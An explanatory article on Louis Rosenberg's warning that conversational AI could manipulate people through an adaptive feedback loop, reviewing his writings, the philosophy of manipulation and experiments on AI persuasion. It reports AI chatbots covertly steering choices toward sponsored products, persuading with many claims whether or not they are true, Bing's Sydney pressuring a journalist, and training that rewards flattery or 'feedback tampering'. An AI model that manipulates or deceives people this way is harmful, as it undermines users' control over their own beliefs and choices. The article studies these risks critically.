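# Louis Rosenberg's "AI manipulation problem"

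## Who is Louis Rosenberg, and what is he warning about?

Louis Rosenberg is an American engineer who built early augmented reality systems in the 1990s and has since founded several technology companies, most recently Unanimous AI. Since early 2023 he has warned that AI systems could steer people through conversation. A system could promote a product or belief on a sponsor's behalf, observe how the listener reacts, and adjust its arguments until the listener buys the product or adopts the belief. Rosenberg calls this the AI manipulation problem and considers it the most dangerous near-term threat from AI.

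In *Conversational Agents*, an undated entry for the XR Guild's online library, Rosenberg defines a conversational agent as an AI system that engages people in natural dialogue. A text-based agent is a chatbot, and one with a synthetic voice is a voice bot. He calls an agent a virtual spokesperson if it also has a face and speaks for a third party.

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) warns that the listener could lose epistemic agency, a term he takes from the philosophers Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch and uses for a person's control over his or her own beliefs. He links this control to democracy, arguing that once citizens lose it, people in power can spread propaganda with little resistance.

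He uses "targeted influence" more loosely, for messages aimed at chosen people to serve an influence objective. That objective is whatever the party behind the message wants them to buy, believe, do or reveal. Social media campaigns already target groups this way. Rosenberg compares these campaigns to buckshot, and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles that correct their course in flight.

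Rosenberg has defined the problem differently in different texts. In a May 2023 essay for the technology site VentureBeat, he describes it as an imbalance of power, in which people talk to agents whose intentions they cannot read. A year later, also in VentureBeat, he defines it as the "fact" that influence through conversation is potentially far more effective than traditional content. The more technical texts describe a feedback loop, a process that measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to choose the next. The loop is the most useful definition because it describes a machine, so one can ask whether anybody has built it and whether it works, which the 2024 definition assumes.

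### Career and commercial position

Rosenberg's early research explains why he worries about simulated people. Between 1991 and 1994 he worked on Virtual Fixtures, a system at what is now the US Air Force Research Laboratory that let users handle real and virtual objects together. The hard part was getting the brain to accept the virtual ones. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) explains this through "distal attribution", the brain's habit of projecting a sensation out into the world. A hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud feels soft ground ahead, although the hand touches only the stick.

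The same habit can make virtual objects seem real if sight, sound and touch agree. His experiments found that a delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between them could spoil the effect. Sharp graphics matter much less, since furniture in a dark room seems real until someone's leg passes through it. If that is right, a simulated person displayed in a pair of glasses would not need to look flawless to pass for someone in the room.

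Rosenberg founded Immersion, a virtual reality and touch-feedback company, in 1993, and later Outland Research, which worked on augmented reality. He also taught at California Polytechnic State University and holds more than 300 patents. Unanimous AI, founded in 2014, began by linking groups of people online to make joint predictions. Its newer products use AI agents to connect people in live discussion, and a platform it introduced in 2024 handles up to 250 participants by text, voice or video.

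Rosenberg has a commercial interest in AI agents that take part in human conversation. His warning concerns a different product, agents that serve a sponsor at the user's expense, and nothing suggests that he gains directly from warning about them. But VentureBeat presents its guest programme as a source of "neutral, non-vested" analysis, and the founder of a conversational AI company fits that description only loosely.

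His position is odder because he once applied for a patent on "conversational advertising". He filed a provisional application in June 2005, and the full text was published in December 2006 with Outland Research as its owner. *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (Rosenberg, 2006) starts from sponsors' complaint that viewers skip commercials, mute them or leave the room. It proposes an automated agent that talks with the viewer about the product. The system would score the viewer's participation by measures such as words spoken, questions asked, time spent and facial expressions, then give the viewer reward units that could be exchanged for films or other media.

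Much of what he now warns about is already there. The system would keep a profile of each user, which could include age, income, political affiliation, "intelligence level" and known medical conditions, and would tailor its pitch to that profile. It would tell a Floridian about a car's air conditioning and a Canadian about its handling in snow. An elderly man from rural Texas would hear a slow male voice with a Texas accent. The system could also record in the profile which look, accent or "conversing strategy" kept a user talking, and use it more often in later conversations.

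The 2005 design is milder than the danger Rosenberg describes today. It relied largely on scripted dialogue with branches for different answers, paid people openly for their attention, and could let them leave. It measured whether users were engaged, but not whether they were being persuaded. Even so, it was a commercial proposal for an agent that learns how to keep a particular customer's attention, and Rosenberg now wants such advertising restricted or banned. That probably reflects some inconsistency and some expertise.

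Rosenberg lists the application under his name in the 2023 paper, as a reference for the meaning of conversational AI. In the 2026 chapter, he cites it only by number and title, next to a call to regulate targeted conversational advertising. He does not discuss his change of position in either text.

### From virtual worlds to chatbots to glasses

Rosenberg was writing about AI manipulation before ChatGPT. *Writings*, the list of works on his website, includes an April 2016 essay for the science site Futurism, "AI isn't Just About Intelligence, but Manipulating Humanity". But he began publishing steadily on the theme only in 2022, when his subject was the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies then hoped people would enter through headsets.

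*Regulation of the Metaverse* (Rosenberg, 2022), presented at a virtual reality conference in March 2022, was mainly about data. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Metaverse*, Rosenberg accepted that virtual worlds must track their users more closely than websites do, but wanted limits on what companies collect, analyse and store. He wanted the tightest limits on emotional data, because third parties could use it for manipulative marketing. In July he presented a second paper on regulation, *Regulating the Metaverse, a Blueprint for the Future* (2022).

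That autumn, Rosenberg (2022) focused on advertising itself in *Marketing in the Metaverse and the Need for Consumer Protections*. He expected it to take two forms, virtual product placements and virtual spokespeople. A virtual product placement is a sponsored object or scene added to a person's surroundings, such as a passer-by, visible only to fans of a team, whose team jersey advertises a nearby sports bar. *Advertising And Privacy*, from the US industry self-regulation body BBB National Programs, quotes his warning that simulated people, products and activities would replace pop-up ads. By then he was also a campaigner of sorts. Metaverse Safety Week's *Speakers 2022* lists him as an adviser to the safety group XRSI and as affiliated with the Responsible Metaverse Alliance.

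At that point the spokesperson had a face but could not hold much of a conversation. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, supplied that ability. In February 2023, Rosenberg published three pieces within three weeks: "The Profound Danger of Conversational AI" in VentureBeat, an essay in Big Think, and "Conversational AI Will Learn to Push Your Buttons" in the financial weekly Barron's. In Big Think he used the name "AI manipulation problem" and wrote that over the previous 18 months it had changed from a theoretical, long-term concern into a near-term danger.

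His example there was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had called itself Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and argued when he replied that he was married. Rosenberg guessed that the model was imitating romance plots in its training data. The case only partly fits his argument. It shows that a chatbot can unsettle an experienced journalist, since Roose slept badly afterward. But the chatbot did not persuade him of anything, and no sponsor had given it an objective.

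The workshop paper followed in April 2023 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. In it, Rosenberg added the idea of epistemic agency and drew the loop as an engineer would, with the person in place of the machine being controlled. His May essay in VentureBeat distinguished advertising that a generative model composes for each viewer, down to the fonts and the season in the background, from persuasion inside a dialogue. For example, someone might ask a website's chatbot for the weather forecast and get a sponsor's message in the answer. Both use personalisation, which means fitting a message to known facts about the person, but only in a dialogue can the person object and the system respond.

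In July he made his case in writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. He introduced "persuasion profiles", records of which arguments work on which user, and complained that the European Union's draft AI Act addressed the problem only peripherally.

The same year, he wrote and produced *Privacy Lost*, a short film meant to educate policymakers and regulators. In it, a couple and their son wear AI glasses at a restaurant. Each sees a different simulated waiter, tailored to that person, who reads their face and talks them into ordering more. The film won prizes at small festivals. Rosenberg uses its fictional story as an illustration, including in the 2026 chapter.

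"Agents of Manipulation", a May 2024 essay in VentureBeat, shifted the warning from the virtual spokesperson, a stranger working for a company, to the user's own assistant. It appeared in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could respond to tone of voice and facial cues, and Google announced Project Astra, an assistant that sees and hears its surroundings. Such an assistant might know more about the user than any human ever has. This makes the worry stronger, because people are on their guard with salespeople but have much less reason to be with a helper they rely on all day.

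He then turned to AI assistants worn on the body. His VentureBeat author page lists an essay on the "Whisperverse", in which AI voices in people's ears become the best channel for influence, followed by one on the powers that context-aware agents would bring in 2025. Another, from late 2025, argued that people who dismiss AI output as "slop" are missing real gains in capability. The book chapter, also from 2025, with a preprint in January 2026, brings together his work on augmented reality in the 1990s and on language models in the 2020s. It also warns that AI could manipulate people by changing how their surroundings look, as well as through a conversational agent. Through AI glasses, a shop could brighten the aisle with the more expensive goods, and a city could hide a homeless encampment behind a simulated construction fence.

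Rosenberg's newest argument is against calling AI a tool. In *What if the real risk of AI isn’t deepfakes — but daily whispers?*, a 2026 guest essay in VentureBeat, he argues that a tool amplifies a person's input, while wearable AI also sends back output that changes what the person thinks, so he prefers the word "prosthetic". Answering a survey by Elon University, Rosenberg (2026) also responds to Steve Jobs's description of the personal computer as a bicycle for the mind. He says that with an interactive agent, nobody can be sure whether the user, the agent or the company that deployed it is steering.

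Few of these texts have been through demanding review. The 2022 papers appeared in the refereed proceedings of fairly small conferences. Workshop organisers usually check papers less strictly than the main CHI conference does. The chapter's publisher, IntechOpen, charges authors a fee and relies on academic editors to vet chapters. The magazine and website pieces are opinion, which editors select without peer review. CEPA attaches a notice that the views are the author's alone, and the Elon essay is one of more than 200 survey responses. Rosenberg reports no persuasion experiment of his own in the workshop paper, the chapter or the essays quoted here. He argues from engineering and cites other people's studies, so his case for the size of the effect depends on those studies.

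### Where he ranks it among AI's dangers

In a May 2023 VentureBeat essay, Rosenberg played down the familiar worries about AI. He expected job losses to hurt for a while, but thought people would adapt as they had to earlier labour-saving machines. He considered mass-produced fake content a major but manageable risk, because governments can require watermarks and software can be trained to detect AI-generated content. He saw machines with a will of their own as a danger in the long run, and had written a picture book for adults about it, *Arrival Mind*, in 2020. But he did not think the systems of 2023 would become sentient without major changes to their structure.

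Rosenberg ranks the two dangers by urgency more than by size. In an essay that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center published in November 2023, he said that AI would likely be both superintelligent and sentient by 2040. Losing control to a superintelligence requires a system that pursues its own aims, whereas even a perfectly obedient system can carry out the manipulation he describes if somebody pays for the objective. The two dangers begin to overlap in the chapter, because Rosenberg expects people who believe an assistant is cleverer than they are to defer to it and stop thinking for themselves.

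Rosenberg thinks policymakers are wrong to treat generative AI as just a cheaper way to make existing kinds of content, such as articles, images and videos. That view leads regulators to worry about deepfakes and fake news, but it leaves out interactive media, which can respond to the person using them. In 2026 he was still making this complaint, writing in VentureBeat that deepfakes and propaganda were significant threats but "not nearly as dangerous" as influence that adapts to the listener.

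He offers no estimate of harm to support that order, and his low ranking of fake content depends on watermarks and detectors working, which he mostly takes for granted. The two dangers also overlap more than the ranking implies. His own worst cases are propaganda and misinformation, such as an agent that convinces someone that a safe medicine is part of a plot, so regulators who worry about false content are already looking at much of the same harm. Rosenberg objects that they look at the message and ignore a speaker that can keep adjusting it until the listener gives in.

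## How would a conversation become a system for steering a person?

Rosenberg's answer is a loop of four steps. In the 2023 workshop paper, Rosenberg describes a system that

1. directs targeted influence at one person,
2. senses how that person reacts,
3. adjusts its tactics to be more persuasive, and
4. goes round again, building up its influence.

Rosenberg concedes that people usually just call this loop a conversation. A good salesperson also hears a hesitation and changes the argument. He worries that software can now do the same on behalf of a third party, and with a whole population at once. In 2023 he wrote that AI manipulation "often" works this way. In his later book chapter on augmented reality, he makes the loop part of the definition of AI manipulation, so a system that persuades people without adapting to them doesn't count.

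### The thermostat model

Rosenberg's model comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to guide a system towards a set goal. His standard example is a home thermostat, and each part of it has a counterpart in the conversation.

| Part | In a heated house | In Rosenberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The temperature the homeowner wants | The influence objective |
| Sensor | A thermometer | Microphones and cameras, with software that interprets words, voice and face |
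| Controller | The thermostat, which switches the heater | The conversational agent, which chooses what to say next |
| Controlled system | The house | The person |

A controller acts on the error, *e* = *r* − *y*, which is the gap between the goal *r* and the measurement *y*. For a thermostat, *r* is the temperature the homeowner wants and *y* is the thermometer's reading. The thermostat turns the heater on when the house is too cold and off when it is too warm. In Rosenberg's version, *r* might be "wants to buy this car" and *y* an estimate of how close the person is to wanting it. The agent keeps changing its approach until the gap closes.

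The thermostat comparison leaves out one difficulty. A thermostat's designer already knows that heaters warm houses, but an agent has to discover which arguments move a particular person, and a bad argument can push that person in the opposite direction.

In the chapter's main example, a man wearing AI glasses is in a coffeehouse. He is looking for a new car, and a sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. While he looks the other way, the glasses add a lifelike couple to a nearby table. The couple make small talk while the system checks whether he is listening, perhaps from a shift in his gaze or a slight smile at a joke. Then they start praising a car they recently bought. They move on to performance if his attention rises when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system if his attention fades when they bring it up. He never speaks during any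 of this, and he may never find out that the couple were an advertisement.

Rosenberg describes no working version of this. *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* gives a simpler hypothetical example that needs no glasses, in which an agent spreads misinformation about a political candidate. The agent picks a casual, emotional style or a formal, logical one to suit the user's stored profile. It then uses the user's own words, the main sensor in this example, to work out whether their resistance is factual or emotional, and tailors its counterarguments to match.

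### The seven asymmetries

Human salespeople use the same loop, so Rosenberg needs a reason to think an agent would be worse. The chapter gives seven "asymmetries" between a person and an agent, several of which overlap.

The agent can learn more about the person than the person can learn about it, through familiarity, emotion and continuity. It may have a file on the person's age, politics and favourite bands, while the person knows nothing about the agent, whose apparent age and background are made up. The agent can read emotion in the person's face and voice, but its own expressions reveal nothing, because software chooses them for effect. The platform also keeps a record of which tactics worked last time, while the person may take each new character for a stranger.

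In an argument, the agent has the advantage over a person in information, strategy and intelligence. It can cherry-pick facts faster than anyone could check them. It may have been trained in sales tactics and cognitive biases, and Rosenberg expects it to out-plan the people it talks to. These advantages produce authority asymmetry, the tendency to defer to a cleverer assistant.

Of these advantages, only emotion and continuity depend much on feedback. A well-informed, clever and authoritative system would have most of the others even if it wrote a single letter and never saw the reader's reaction. Some of the contrasts with human salespeople are also overdrawn, since salespeople fake warmth too, and their employers keep customer records. But a human sales force cannot easily give every friendly stranger a customer meets the same memory of that customer.

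That memory may matter more than anything else on the list, and some arithmetic shows why. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose an agent has three styles of argument, which win a favourable reaction from one user 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The agent starts without these figures. Over 100 turns, it could try each style ten times and then keep the best. The 30 trial turns bring 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 favourable reactions on average, and the other 70 bring 35, assuming that the agent identifies the best style correctly. That makes 45, against about 33 for an agent that chooses at random. (Ten trials per style would actually point to the wrong one about a fifth of the time, which lowers the average to roughly 42.)

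The advantage disappears in a conversation of six turns. Trying each style twice takes up the whole conversation and yields two favourable reactions on average, no better than choosing styles at random. An agent with records from earlier conversations could use the best style from the start and expect three. So the loop needs either long contact or stored records. An assistant that someone talks to all day could have both, while a chatbot on a car dealer's website may have neither.

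A company could get round this by learning from other customers first, so that its agent starts with a good guess about how to steer a new one. The feedback loop would then cover a population, which is not quite what Rosenberg describes, though the new customer would hardly notice the difference.

### What can the sensors measure?

The arithmetic depends on the agent being able to recognise a favourable reaction. Unlike a thermostat, which can measure the temperature it controls, the agent has to infer what a person believes from signs. Rosenberg argues that AI will read these signs better than people do. He says it can already detect micro-expressions, faint changes in facial blood flow and tiny changes in pupil size, all of which he takes to reveal emotion.

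Software has become good at judging what a face appears to express. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven image-and-text models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for emotion. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, such as elation and anger, two experts agreed with each other at 0.468, while the models agreed with an individual expert at 0.553 on average. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the ability doesn't require a very large model. But across all 40 emotions, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.20. Their ratings also record how a face looks to an observer, and the people in the portraits aren't real, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell what someone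 feels.

Real people don't always look the way they feel. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) covers two studies of people working with robots. In one study, a model's descriptions of participants' emotions had a similarity of 0.860 to human observers' descriptions, but in the other, the similarity to participants' own reports was only 0.693. Participants reported their feelings after the task, so faulty memory may explain part of the gap.

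El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, found a much larger gap in speech. They tested models trained on observers' judgements against what speakers said they felt. In unscripted monologues, the models could barely tell how calm or excited a speaker felt, with agreement near 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were better at telling positive from negative feelings, at about 0.3, and the best reached 0.6 to 0.8 when the speaker talked about something personally important.

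That last result supports Rosenberg's argument, since health, money and politics are personal to many people. It is provisional because a language model classified which passages were important. The highest scores also came from a model that processed transcripts, so they provide little evidence of superhuman perception of the voice.

Facial expressions are only weakly linked to feelings. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies on six emotions, including fear and disgust. The correlation between an emotion and its expected facial expression was only 0.31, and people showed that expression in about 22% of cases. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* also describes the relationship as weak and variable.

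Other evidence supports Rosenberg. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to emotive videos and found that expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what viewers said they felt, despite huge differences between individuals. A system that watched the same person for months might learn to allow for some of those differences.

Micro-expressions are harder to read. These involuntary facial movements generally last no more than half a second and can appear when someone tries to hide an emotion. In *MEGC2026*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) set a public challenge for models that answer questions about micro-expressions. Their small baseline models sorted 24 short clips into positive, negative and surprised with an average recall of 0.33 to 0.42 (guessing would give 0.33). In long videos, the models miscounted micro-expressions by more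 than six on average.

Specialised systems do better than these baselines, which were set for other entrants to beat. *SAC$^2$-Net* (2026) describes a system that outperformed its rivals on several face datasets, including one it was not trained on. Rosenberg's scenario is more demanding, because the sensors would have to work live while the person talks, eats and looks around.

*Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) reports that eye-tracking data helped a model predict what people felt as they watched actors. The model was better at predicting whether they thought the actor's emotion was positive or negative. Pupil size is an awkward signal because it also changes with light. The chapter mentions pupil contraction as a sign of attention in one place and dilation as a sign of emotion in another.

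Even a perfect reading of someone's emotions would not show what they believe, since a person can enjoy a sales pitch and buy nothing. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) discusses this kind of gap in terms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The paper cites a summarising system that learned to score highly on an automated estimate of human approval while people rated its summaries poorly. An agent trained to make people smile might likewise get better at pleasing them without getting better at persuading them.

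A more modest version of the model still holds despite these problems, because the agent can also use what the person says. Rosenberg's 2023 paper lists verbal replies before voices, faces or pupils. An objection typed into a chat window is much clearer evidence than a raised eyebrow, and a completed purchase is clearer still. The loop should therefore work best for sales and worst for private beliefs, which somewhat weakens Rosenberg's warning about epistemic agency, people's control over their own beliefs.

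An agent may not need to read people well to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders argue for one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. Some persuaders could see what their target knew and valued, and others had to find out through conversation. The AI persuader was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that newer ones have since overtaken. When the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, and persuaders had to find out what it knew and valued, o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. Yet when the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, with a statistically clear lead when it could see the targets' views.

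Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric can persuade people even when the speaker has little insight into their minds. Newer models may be better at inferring what people think. But if persuading people and understanding their minds are separate skills, a feedback loop may add less to an agent's power than Rosenberg assumes, and an agent without one may be more dangerous than his definition implies.

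### DeepNash

Rosenberg cites DeepNash as evidence that AI can be cunning. DeepMind built the system in 2022 to play Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. By his account, it learned to bluff human opponents and to sacrifice pieces in order to win later. He uses the example to answer people who doubt that AI could match a skilled human persuader.

DeepNash shows that a machine can learn to deceive when deception helps it win, but this does little to answer the question. Stratego has fixed rules, a limited choice of moves and a clear winner, and players don't have to persuade each other to do anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss a closer game, Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances to capture territory. Even there, everyone knows that the others are trying to win. Experiments in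 which AI systems talk to people about their real opinions are far better evidence than either game.

### Persuasion or manipulation?

A feedback loop is not enough to make a system manipulative, because good teaching follows the same four steps. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. To be useful, the software has to influence students, check the result and adjust.

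Manipulating people also doesn't require adapting to their responses. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The smell is the same for every buyer and doesn't change with how they respond.

Klenk uses such cases to test several philosophical accounts of manipulation. One popular account defines it as hidden influence. This fits the coffeehouse couple, but buyers may know what the cookies are for and still be swayed by them. Another account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. But charm and peer pressure can manipulate without bypassing reason, and people harmlessly skip conscious deliberation whenever they take someone's word for something.

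The philosopher Robert Noggle instead thinks manipulation requires an intention to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Klenk objects that this excludes unintended manipulation. His example is automated A/B testing, in which software compares versions of a web page and installs whichever performs best. The winning page may be manipulative even though its owner only wanted more sales.

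Klenk's own criterion is indifference. Influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the method was not chosen in order to show people reasons. This gives Rosenberg his best reply, because it shifts the question to what a loop selects for. A tutor's loop checks whether the student understands, while a sponsor's loop checks whether the customer gives in and keeps whatever works, whether that is a fact about fuel economy or a remark that plays on the customer's insecurities. Everything the agent says could be true, and it would still be manipulation by Klenk's test. Rosenberg's definition needs this condition, and with it the four steps describe an efficient way to manipulate people.

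Carroll and colleagues instead analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents. On that view, an agent that openly names its sponsor might no longer be manipulative, while on Klenk's view it might be as manipulative as before. The disagreement affects how much to expect from the disclosure rules Rosenberg proposes.

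Epistemic agency is a person's control over their own beliefs, which is a separate matter from the agent's methods. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses Claire, a woman who grew up with racist beliefs and later learns that science does not support them. Coeckelbergh stresses that she remains free in principle to revise her beliefs, but finds this harder if a propagandist targets her or if she is in an online bubble, even one that nobody designed to keep her from changing her mind.

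This account explains the harm more carefully than a comparison between people and heated houses. It also means that people can lose some control over their beliefs without a manipulator or a feedback loop, for instance by deferring to an assistant they consider wiser. Changing one's mind does not in itself mean losing control. If an agent gave Claire a good argument against racism, which she could examine and reject, she would have more control over her beliefs than before.

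### Does the problem need a sponsor?

In most of Rosenberg's examples, someone sets the AI's influence objective. The exception is Sydney, the Bing chatbot that declared its love for Kevin Roose. In Big Think, Rosenberg treats this as a case of the manipulation problem arising "organically", without ill intent.

The conversation looks like Rosenberg's loop, since the chatbot made an appeal, met resistance and tried a new argument. But it lacks a reference, because nobody had given the system the goal of winning Roose's love. If the chatbot was only imitating a romance plot, as Rosenberg guesses, it was not correcting its course towards any goal, like a heater that stays on whatever the temperature. Sydney shows that a chatbot can pressure someone without a sponsor, but it is a poor example of the control system that Rosenberg warns about.

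Training could supply the missing reference. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways manipulation can arise without a designer intending it. A model can copy manipulation from human writing, which is Rosenberg's guess about Sydney, or training can reward it. When developers train a model to win people's approval, they may also reinforce flattery and false confidence. Kenton and colleagues, whose definition of manipulation doesn't require intent, warn of "feedback tampering", in which an agent manipulates people into rating it more highly.

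A company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations has set a goal for the loop, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as an influence objective. Rosenberg's model can cover this case if the loop's reference goal includes whatever the training rewards. Klenk's A/B test is a better example than Sydney because the software actually measures its effect on people and keeps what works, though nobody instructed it to manipulate them.

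## Do experiments show that adaptive AI conversation persuades better?

AI chatbots now out-persuade skilled people in text conversations, and talking with one changes minds more than reading a short message. There is much less evidence that chatbots persuade by assessing each person and adapting to them, as Rosenberg's feedback loop requires. In the 2026 chapter, Rosenberg attributes the unique risk to the "interactive and adaptive nature" of AI influence. That phrase covers several claims that researchers can test separately: AI persuades better than skilled people, dialogue persuades better than a fixed message, personal data makes AI more persuasive, sensing reactions live increases the effect further, and the effect lasts.

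### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives effects in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the agreement scale.

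| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

(The lead over the coached debaters uses only the AI conversations from the coaching experiment.)

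The humans had good reason to try hard, since the best persuader in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for and were paid for about eight hours of research. Those who returned for coaching spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance.

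None of the 318 estimates of an individual human's persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. These results are much stronger evidence than DeepNash for Rosenberg's belief that AI can outclass human persuaders.

### Why the AI won

The AI had an obvious advantage in speed. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. So Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

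That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI persuades better because it adapts to people. The slowed-down AI could still read every reply and change its approach, so if this were its main advantage over the debaters, it should have kept some of its lead. But the constraint did reduce how much information the AI gave, from about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation to about 12.

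Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by almost 12 points out of 100, and lowered their sense that it understood them by about 7.

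The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a larger share of the claims was false. A dishonest sponsor could exploit this without using a camera or microphone.

The evidence for this explanation is strong but not conclusive, because nobody varied the number of claims on its own. The constraint changed length and speed together, and a short message has less room for both tailoring and facts. Long, fast messages may also have given people less chance to think of objections.

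If AI persuades better mainly because it says more, Rosenberg's virtual spokesperson might persuade less well than a plain text chat. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, so the spokesperson would need about two minutes to say a 294-word message. The debaters managed only about 34 words a minute in text, so they could say much more by speaking. Both effects could shrink the AI's lead. A friendly voice and face might make up for that, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text between strangers.

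### Getting people to act

Rosenberg also worries about what people buy and do, where facts seem to matter less. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in total. In the second, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

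Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose and combine techniques during the conversation, which resembles how Rosenberg's agent adjusts its tactics. The best single technique, helping people form a concrete plan to act, reached 21.2 points, so letting the model choose added only 2.5 points.

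The effect on signing appeared mainly among people who already supported the cause. Someone who signs a petition they agree with has not lost control of a belief, so the large effect is weaker evidence of a threat to epistemic agency than it first seems. This might not matter to a sponsor such as a car company, which also profits from selling to people who already like its cars.

In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured charitable giving. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, but participants also rated it higher for emotional appeal and for helping them plan,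 so it is hard to tell why the AI raised more.

In the experiment closest to Rosenberg's sponsored agent, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade.

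The chat format itself therefore had little effect, and most of the persuasion came from giving the chatbot an objective to influence people. Results were similar across five models. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported bias.

Raising doubts about unsponsored books or describing them flatly predicted the chatbots' success better than praising the sponsored ones did. Tying a book to the reader's tastes also predicted success. These are correlations, because the experiment did not control when the chatbots used each tactic. The stakes were also low, since participants expected a free book and roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to the one they had chosen. But people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone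 else, so they did not seem to want them any less.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports that a chatbot's steering flipped 36% of participants' choices between books, and that it worked even on people who correctly guessed the direction of the steering.

### Dialogue against a fixed message

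Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared conversation with a fixed text as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, while others talked to the model that had written it. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further.

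Rosenberg is right that conversation persuades better, but this comparison does not show that adaptation is the reason. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, with seven turns, so the AI could present many more arguments than fit into 200 words. A better test would give some participants the transcript of somebody else's conversation, so that they read just as many arguments but none written in response to what they had said.

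Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro against information cards that argued for one side in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Their 10,101 participants lived in the US, the UK and India, and considered public policies, investments or health supplements. The AI beat the cards most clearly on investments and less clearly on policy. On supplements, a version with no instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards.

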